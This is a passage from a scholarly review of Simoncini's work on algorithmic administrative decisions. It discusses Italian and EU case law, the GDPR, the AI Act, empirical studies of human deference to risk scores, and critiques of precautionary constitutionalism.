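| Human in the loop | "è necessario che la macchina interagisca con l'essere umano" (the machine must interact with the human being) | the same words |
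| Correcting data | "rettificare i dati in 'ingresso'" (correct the "input" data) | the same words |

Some of the overlap comes from the GDPR, since both texts quote recital 71 at length and borrow the Regulation's phrase about meaningful information. Two shared errors cannot come from the legislation. Both texts cite Article 42 of the EU Charter for the right to good administration, which is in Article 41. Both also misquote Article 22 of the GDPR in the same way, omitting "similarly" from the description of a decision that produces legal effects concerning the person or "similarly significantly" affects them.

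The court's wording differs from Simoncini's in places. Simoncini writes that an algorithm can be discriminatory, and so unconstitutional, even if people understand it and it is not the only ground for the decision. The court keeps the structure of this sentence but requires only that the algorithm not be discriminatory, and leaves out the word "unconstitutional". Simoncini also notes that the duty to correct input data appears in the recital "but not in the text of the Regulation". The court omits this qualification and presents non-discrimination as a fundamental principle of European law.

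The court names neither Simoncini nor any other scholar. This omission reveals little about its sources, because the implementing provisions of Italy's code of civil procedure require judges to leave out citations of legal authors, and administrative courts generally do the same. The court and Simoncini may also have both drawn on an earlier text. Carloni writes that the judges had benefited from the scholarly debate but does not trace this passage to anyone. In the later chapter, Simoncini lists the court's three principles and refers readers to his own work of 2019, but does not say that the court used it. The chapter correctly cites Article 41 of the Charter.

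### The objection the court did not take up

The court adopted the principle of non-exclusivity but did not address Simoncini's objection that a human who is free to overrule the system will tend in time to follow it. It came close when it observed that automated decisions take on an "aura" of neutrality although their design involves many value choices, and when it described the GDPR as an attempt to limit discrimination that arises from blind trust in algorithms. But it did not discuss the convenience of following the output or the risk to an official who departs from it.

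Its test is correspondingly modest. It requires a human contribution "capable" of checking or refuting the result, but the official need not actually do either. Carloni observes that this allows the human merely to validate a result the machine has already produced, and that this is more permissive than Article 22. Simoncini had proposed a stricter test, under which the human should be able to give their own reasons for agreeing with the algorithm.

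The judgment does ease the problem of proof in another way. The authority must show how the program worked and that it worked lawfully, so a teacher can win without proving that nobody reviewed the result. But this helps only against an opaque system. If the authority documents its software well and an official approves every output without reading it, the person affected still has to show that there was no real review.

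### Later rulings

The Council of State repeated the approach in judgment 881 of 4 February 2020, again accepting automation in discretionary decisions and requiring the technical formula to be explained in legal terms. A week later, Sola (2020), in *La giurisprudenza e la sfida dell'utilizzo di algoritmi nel procedimento amministrativo*, described judgment 8472 as a new confirmation that automated administrative decisions were admissible.

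A less noticed line of cases concerns online application systems that shut people out, for instance when the site fails shortly before a deadline. In judgment 3148 of 18 May 2020, the Council of State held that computer procedures must have a "serving" role toward administrative ones, the idea TAR Lazio had used in 2018. Judges in these cases also called for parallel, traditional procedures that an authority could start in an emergency. In judgment 7406 of 1 June 2020, TAR Lazio criticized systems that exclude applicants because of mere technical faults and so, in effect, exercise administrative power impersonally.

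These rulings make non-exclusivity concrete, since an applicant needs someone who can accept an application when the computer will not. But the failures in these cases were visible, and Simoncini worries mainly about a system that appears to work, so that nobody sees a reason to step in.

In 2021 the Council of State considered the meaning of "algorithm" in a dispute over a public tender for pacemakers. In judgment 7891, the court reserved the term "artificial intelligence" for systems that use machine learning and treated rule-based programs as traditional algorithms (quoted in Benelli 2025, *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza*). The teacher software in the earlier cases was rule-based, so the court had never had to decide what "full knowability" requires of a system that learns.

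### Italian legislation

The three principles entered legislation with the public contracts code of 2023, Legislative Decree 36/2023. Under Article 30, contracting authorities must automate their activities where possible, including with artificial intelligence, and automated decisions must meet the principles of knowability and comprehensibility, non-exclusivity and algorithmic non-discrimination. Non-exclusivity is again defined as requiring a human contribution able to "controllare, validare ovvero smentire" the decision. This phrase appears on page 79 of Simoncini's article, though the wording in the code may not have come directly from there.

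Article 30 is in some ways stronger than the case law. Authorities must publish a list of the systems they use, and when they buy or develop one, they must secure the source code, its documentation and anything else needed to understand how it works. The clause on non-exclusivity also has none of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. But the article covers only public contracts, and its rights to information belong to the businesses that bid for them, so a teacher seeking a transfer cannot rely on it directly.

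Law 132/2025, Italy's general law on artificial intelligence, applies more widely. Under Article 14, public authorities may use AI only as a tool to support their decisions, and the human decision-maker remains solely responsible. Authorities must ensure that people can know how the system works and trace its use. Article 15 reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting judicial measures.

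This is closer to TAR Lazio's position in 2018 than to the Council of State's encouragement of fully automated procedures. It also has the weakness that Simoncini identified, since making an official legally responsible for a decision does not ensure that the official has examined it. Article 14 requires authorities to train staff and take organizational measures to ensure responsible use of AI, but it does not require officials to record why they agreed with an output.

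### The Court of Justice on scores and explanations

Simoncini wrote in 2019 that the Court of Justice of the European Union would have to clarify what a decision based "solely" on automated processing means. The Court did so on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score, and it told her only in general terms how it calculated scores. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, since the lender had refused the loan.

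The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led the lender to refuse the loan. The judges feared a gap in protection if only the lender's step counted as the decision, because the agency would escape Article 22 and the lender would not have the information about the logic behind the score.

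Of these courts' rulings, *SCHUFA* comes closest to Simoncini's idea of capture. A nominal human decision no longer takes the score outside Article 22 if the human relies heavily on it. The claimant must still establish that reliance, which is easier for a lender with thousands of similar applications than for a single criminal sentence. A judge who stated, as in *Loomis*, that the result would have been the same without the score would be denying such reliance. *SCHUFA* also concerned private contracts, and whoever produces the score can still invoke the exceptions in Article 22.

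The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), concerned knowability. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. On 27 February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computational step is sufficient. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the outcome. If the company invokes trade secrets, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

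TAR Lazio had faced the opposite problem in 2017. The education ministry first answered the union with a "description of the algorithm" that listed four general steps. The court found this evasive and ordered access to the source code. Together, the rulings suggest that experts may need the code to find errors, while the person affected needs an explanation in ordinary language.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* also partly answers Simoncini's doubt whether information about the logic of a neural network makes sense. Someone can test how the output changes when an applicant's income changes, even if nobody can retrace the calculation. The test shows the applicant what mattered, but it doesn't show whether that was a good reason, as Simoncini wanted an intelligible decision to do.

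### The AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, comes closest to meeting Simoncini's demand that the law intervene while engineers are designing a system. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, credit, public benefits, policing and the courts. A tool like COMPAS would normally count as high-risk. Article 5 also prohibits some predictions of criminal offences that rest on profiling alone.

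Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures to prevent or reduce them. This turns much of recital 71 into a binding duty. But like Simoncini, the legislature does not say which measure of fairness should prevail when several conflict.

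Article 14 requires that the system be designed so that people can oversee it and disregard or reverse its output. It also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and requires that overseers be enabled to remain aware of it. Legislators thus recognized much of what Simoncini calls the practical force of the algorithm. Awareness is a limited remedy, however, because he attributes deference mainly to convenience and fear of blame, which a warning does not change.

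Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to decisions taken "on the basis of" the output of most high-risk systems, so it can cover decisions in which a human took part, unlike the GDPR's rules for decisions based solely on automated processing. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful.

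The EU AI Act would probably not have helped the Italian teachers. Its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules defined entirely by people, and Law 132/2025 uses the Act's definition of AI. Outside public contracts, the Council of State's principles are still the main protection against such software, alongside the GDPR and Law 241/1990.

Under the Act's original timetable, most duties for these high-risk uses were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. An automated decision could then count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would widen one of the exceptions that Simoncini already considered too broad. Both proposals needed the agreement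 of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, so readers should check the consolidated texts for the current dates and the wording of Article 22.

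## How scholars have used and disputed the article

Italian legal scholars mostly cite Simoncini's article in passing. Salazar uses it in discussing disinformation, part of the indirect influence of technology that the article mentions and then sets aside. Nardocci uses it in discussing machines that stand between people and events, a topic closer to its central claim about means and agents. More recent authors also cite Simoncini's later work. Toscano (2025), in *Oltre il risk based approach verso un costituzionalismo algoritmico sostanziale*, lists a 2023 article by Simoncini in a note, alongside works by Donati, Pollicino and others. Longo (2026), writing in the legal journal *Questione Giustizia*, cites a 2024 article by Simoncini on predictive justice (note 6).

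Simoncini himself makes the fullest use of the article in his later writing. His 2020 chapter on algorithmic administration refers to it for the three principles (p. 19), non-discrimination (p. 37) and the practical force of the algorithm (p. 39). Most of the other works discussed below deal with the same questions but do not reply to him.

### Is the Italian rule stricter or looser than the GDPR?

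Carloni finds the Italian judges' version of non-exclusivity looser than Article 22 of the GDPR, since a human may merely validate the machine's result. In the 2020 chapter, Simoncini instead calls the Italian protection broader and stronger than the European one (pp. 27–30), because the GDPR has exceptions for contracts, statutes and consent. He argues that the Italian courts derive their ban directly from the constitution, so neither consent, nor a contract, nor even a statute passed for the purpose could make up for a breach.

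Simoncini asks how many decisions the rule covers, while Carloni asks how much the human has to do. Both could be right, since a rule without exceptions is still weak if a signature is enough to satisfy it.

Simoncini's side of the comparison is less well supported, however. The constitutional language he quotes comes from TAR Lazio's 2018 judgments, and the Council of State had already distanced itself from those judgments when he wrote. He also cites the Council of State's December 2019 judgments as support for a ban on exclusively algorithmic decisions (p. 27), although judgment 8472 encourages fully automated procedures.

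Barbara Marchetti asked in BioLaw Journal in 2021 whether a human in the loop protects the person affected by an administrative decision. That depends largely on what the human can do. An official who sees only the final score, has two minutes for each file and needs a superior's permission to disagree satisfies the wording of a rule requiring human involvement but adds very little protection.

Simoncini proposes giving the human a definite task by reading Article 22 together with Articles 13 to 15, the GDPR's rules on information about a decision's logic (p. 33). The human would supply that information, which would then serve as the reasons for the decision. He thinks this could also narrow Article 22's exceptions, because someone would have to explain the decision even where the person affected had consented to automation. But Articles 13 to 15 require the controller to provide information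 without saying that a human must take part in the decision.

French law separates the two requirements. In June 2018, the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld a law that allowed some administrative decisions to rest on an algorithm alone. A group of senators had objected that a self-learning algorithm could revise its own rules, so the administration would no longer know which rules it had applied. The court answered that the authority must control the processing and any changes to it, and be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in their case. Simoncini welcomes the decision as a further push towards intelligible reasons (pp. 33–34). But the decision also counts against non-exclusivity, because the court accepted control and explanation in place of a human decision in each case.

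### Do judges and officials follow the algorithm?

The 2019 article offers no measurements to support its claim that an automated system captures the decision over time. In 2020, Simoncini writes that he has "tried to demonstrate" this claim elsewhere and cites the 2019 article (p. 39). Researchers have since measured how judges and officials respond to algorithmic advice, and some of the results contradict his claim.

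Kentucky is a good test because a 2011 statute required judges there to consider an algorithm's risk assessment when deciding bail, the conditions on which a defendant goes free before trial. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change. If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without having to pay, but only 29% were at the first bail decision. The law changed how judges set bail, but the effect wore off as they returned to their earlier habits.

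Sentencing in Virginia followed a similar course. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But judges also systematically departed from the scores by being lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk largely because of their age. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, which is the reverse of the trend Simoncini predicts.

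A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the state where Loomis was sentenced, showed the judge a pretrial risk assessment, not COMPAS, in some cases but not in others. Imai and colleagues (2023) found that seeing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used the same trial and found that the assessment's recommendations did not make decisions on cash bail more accurate.

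Researchers have studied administrative officials less. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group made up of civil servants. Participants received a prediction that conflicted with other information. Some were told that it came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. This counts against the idea that machines have special authority, but it doesn't show that people resist advice in general. The participants also judged hypothetical cases in a survey, without the backlog and fear of blame that Simoncini emphasizes.

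The best evidence for Simoncini's argument comes from Polish job centres, where software sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but according to Jędrzej Niklas (2019), writing for AlgorithmWatch, they questioned fewer than one in a hundred results. The reasons given were lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective, almost exactly those in Simoncini's article. However, a low rate of changes does not prove that the software captured the clerks' decisions, because clerks also leave a result alone when they agree with it.

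The evidence therefore better fits the narrower claim that people follow the system when departing from it means more work or risk for them than complying, so capture is not a general law. American judges have secure positions and no supervisor who must approve a departure, while Polish clerks had little time and worried about their superiors. In *Il linguaggio dell'intelligenza artificiale e la tutela costituzionale dei diritti*, Simoncini (2023) gives the fitting example of a bank manager who may reject the software's credit profile but has to ask a higher level for authorisation to do so (p. 9). If the narrower claim is right, a court or an authority can reduce capture by changing working conditions, for example by requiring the same written reasons from officials who agree with the system as from those who don't.

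The 2023 article still presents capture as close to inevitable (pp. 15–16). It adds the example of a judge with a backlog of similar cases and performance targets to meet, and compares decision software to satellite navigation, which drivers may ignore but rarely do. These examples make the mechanism easier to picture, but they still don't measure it.

### Precaution and its alternatives

The 2019 article mentions Cass Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle but does not answer it. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argues that a strong version of the principle gives no guidance because every option carries risks. Strict testing protects some patients from dangerous drugs but delays useful drugs for others. A principle that forbids any step that might cause serious harm would forbid both approving a drug and delaying it. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they concentrate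 on the more vivid danger.

The objection applies to algorithmic decisions. A court that refuses to use a risk score still has to estimate risk, and the judge's own estimate can also be wrong or biased. Delaying software for welfare claims may protect some people from automated errors but leave others waiting months for money.

Adrian Vermeule makes a related argument against "precautionary constitutionalism" in *The Constitution of Risk* (2014). Simoncini's English abstract uses the same phrase for his own proposal. Vermeule argues that safeguards against one abuse of power can create or worsen others, so people who design constitutions should weigh all the risks together. The Council of State had a risk of this kind in mind when it said that automation could reduce officials' negligence and bad faith.

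Simoncini has a good reply to Sunstein, who accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of decisive evidence is no reason to refuse to regulate. The 2019 article's formula is of this kind (p. 86). But the weak version permits regulation without specifying how much, so it cannot by itself justify the rules above ordinary legislation that Simoncini wants.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel offers a way to defend something stronger. He requires a precaution to be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle used to justify it must not also condemn it. He prefers the less costly of the measures that pass this test. A ban on welfare software would fail if the delays it caused threatened harm as serious and as likely as the errors it prevented. A trial in one province, with records of every decision and a way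 to switch the system off, could pass. To use this defence, Simoncini would have to set the threshold of harm that his article leaves open.

Other scholars try to protect constitutional freedoms without relying on precaution. Carlo Casonato, in *Costituzione e intelligenza artificiale* (2019), proposes giving people new rights to know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine, to receive an explanation, and to have a human take a meaningful part in decisions about them. The last two overlap with Simoncini's principles. Casonato also proposes a right to "discontinuity", which would protect people from profiling that continually reflects their past choices back at them. This right covers the news feeds and recommendations that Simoncini's three principles leave out. Such rights belong to identifiable people who can go to court, but usually only after the system is in use and only if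 they notice a problem.

Toscano wants systems to be designed to be compatible with the constitution, which would go beyond the risk-based approach of the EU's AI Act. This is close to Simoncini's hybrid constitutional law. A design requirement can prevent harm to people who would never sue. It works well for duties that engineers can check, such as keeping records or allowing an official to reverse a result. Equality is harder to build in, because measures of fairness conflict and the constitution does not specify which to use.

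### How Simoncini developed the argument

The 2019 article takes part of its technical basis from a paper that Simoncini and the physicist Samir Suweis published the same year in *Rivista di filosofia del diritto*. The paper is about what they call a change of paradigm in AI, from rule-based programs to machine learning. Simoncini's 2023 article illustrates the change with spam filters, which improved once programmers stopped trying to define spam and gave the machine millions of sorted messages (pp. 20–21). For lawyers, Simoncini writes, the drawback is that a learning system can predict an event but can't state the general and abstract law that the event is an instance of (p. 22).

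The 2020 chapter applies this to public administration. Simoncini distinguishes digital administration, where officials use computers to write, store or send decisions, from algorithmic administration, where the computer determines their content (pp. 4–6). Algorithmic administration raises a problem that the 2019 article did not treat in this form. In Italian legal theory, a legal act expresses a will, and the classic authors assume that the will is human. An algorithmic decision would then be an "act without will" (p. 26). One could classify it as a mere fact, like a flood, but then the rules on the validity of acts would not apply to it. Simoncini considers an outright ban unrealistic and calls for a special legal regime for such decisions. Even without one, he argues, the authority would remain liable for the damage they cause.

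Simoncini calls this regime a "constitutional" rule of technology, by analogy with the rule of law. He is partly criticizing the Council of State, whose idea of an algorithmic rule he thinks suits only non-discretionary powers and ordinary programs. He argues that learning systems need new principles (p. 20).

The chapter also reduces the three principles to two, non-exclusivity and comprehensibility (p. 38). It makes non-discrimination part of comprehensibility, because people need to see the reasons for a decision to find out whether it discriminates. This change is questionable, because understanding a rule helps expose discrimination but doesn't make the rule fair. A few pages earlier, the same chapter repeats that a perfectly comprehensible algorithm can still discriminate (pp. 34–35).

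A case in the 2023 article shows why the difference matters (pp. 31–33). The delivery company Deliveroo ranked its Italian riders by reliability and participation, and those with better scores could book shifts first. Riders lost points if they cancelled less than 24 hours before a shift or failed to log in within 15 minutes of its start. Trade unions in Bologna sued, and the labour court found the system discriminatory because it treated riders who were ill or on strike the same as those who stayed away for trivial reasons. The company acknowledged that the platform did not consider the reasons. Everyone could understand the rule, but it was unlawful because it ignored riders' reasons. Simoncini concludes that an automated decision must be as reasonable as a human one, which restores some of the independence that non-discrimination had lost in 2020.

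The main addition in 2023 is a constitutional right not to be subject to decisions by incomprehensible AI systems (p. 35). Simoncini bases it on Article 24 of the Italian Constitution, which guarantees the right to go to court and to defend oneself. Nobody can effectively challenge a decision without knowing its grounds. He distinguishes two requirements (p. 36):

- **Linguistic comprehensibility:** the person can learn, in a language they understand, which facts and criteria the decision rests on.
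- **Logical comprehensibility:** the person can reconstruct how those facts and criteria connect and how much weight each one had.

Simoncini's best legal support is the Constitutional Court's case law on foreigners. In judgment 227 of 2000, the Court held that the right to challenge an administrative act presupposes that the person can know its content, so the authority must use a language they understand. If translation into the person's own language is impossible, the authority may use a widely spoken one, such as English or French. He wants public authorities to provide a similar "vehicular" language between the machine and the citizen (p. 37).

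The analogy works for source code, which an expert can translate, but less well for a neural network. Software can produce a fluent justification for almost any result, so a court would need to check whether the justification matches what determined the outcome.

This right is easier to enforce than constitutional precaution because it has a legal text, a holder and a court to enforce it. Simoncini also gives it priority over ordinary regulation, which would be unconstitutional if it ignored comprehensibility (p. 35). He suggests extending it to private companies that hold power over the other party, such as the very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (p. 38). He argues that private law already requires reasons in unequal relationships, for example when an employer dismisses a worker. The 2020 chapter and the 2023 article both keep the idea of the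 algorithm's practical force, but neither develops the doctrine of precaution. The vocabulary also changes, since in 2019 an algorithm had to be *razionabile* and not just reasonable, while the conclusion of the 2023 article calls for a right to "reasonable" technology.

In *AI Act e digital constitutionalism*, Simoncini (2025) gives a mixed assessment of the AI Act, which he describes as a market regulation based on risks, not an instrument based on rights (p. 237). He considers its duty of human oversight weaker than Article 22 of the GDPR, and its transparency duty a reduced version of the general right to explanation that he had defended. He most favours the rules on data quality, which he calls potentially revolutionary because they move attention from algorithms to the data used to train them (p. 238). This point takes up his 2019 argument about unjust data. But he overstates Article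 10 when he writes that the Act allows only training data free of bias.

Simoncini returns to precaution only when he discusses artificial general intelligence, meaning systems able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. He regards it as a gap that the Act does not prohibit such systems, and he reports a growing global consensus for a ban or at least a moratorium (p. 238), but gives no source for this claim. He also equates such systems with "agentic" AI, a term that normally covers any system that carries out multi-step tasks with some independence, so a ban on agentic AI would include many ordinary products.

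For other systems, he now puts more emphasis on the costs of regulation. He cites Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, according to which the EU passed about 13,000 acts between 2019 and 2024, while the United States passed about 3,500 laws and 2,000 resolutions at federal level. Simoncini warns that companies will evade rules they find too expensive, or leave the European market, and he calls for simpler rules to protect rights better (pp. 239–240).
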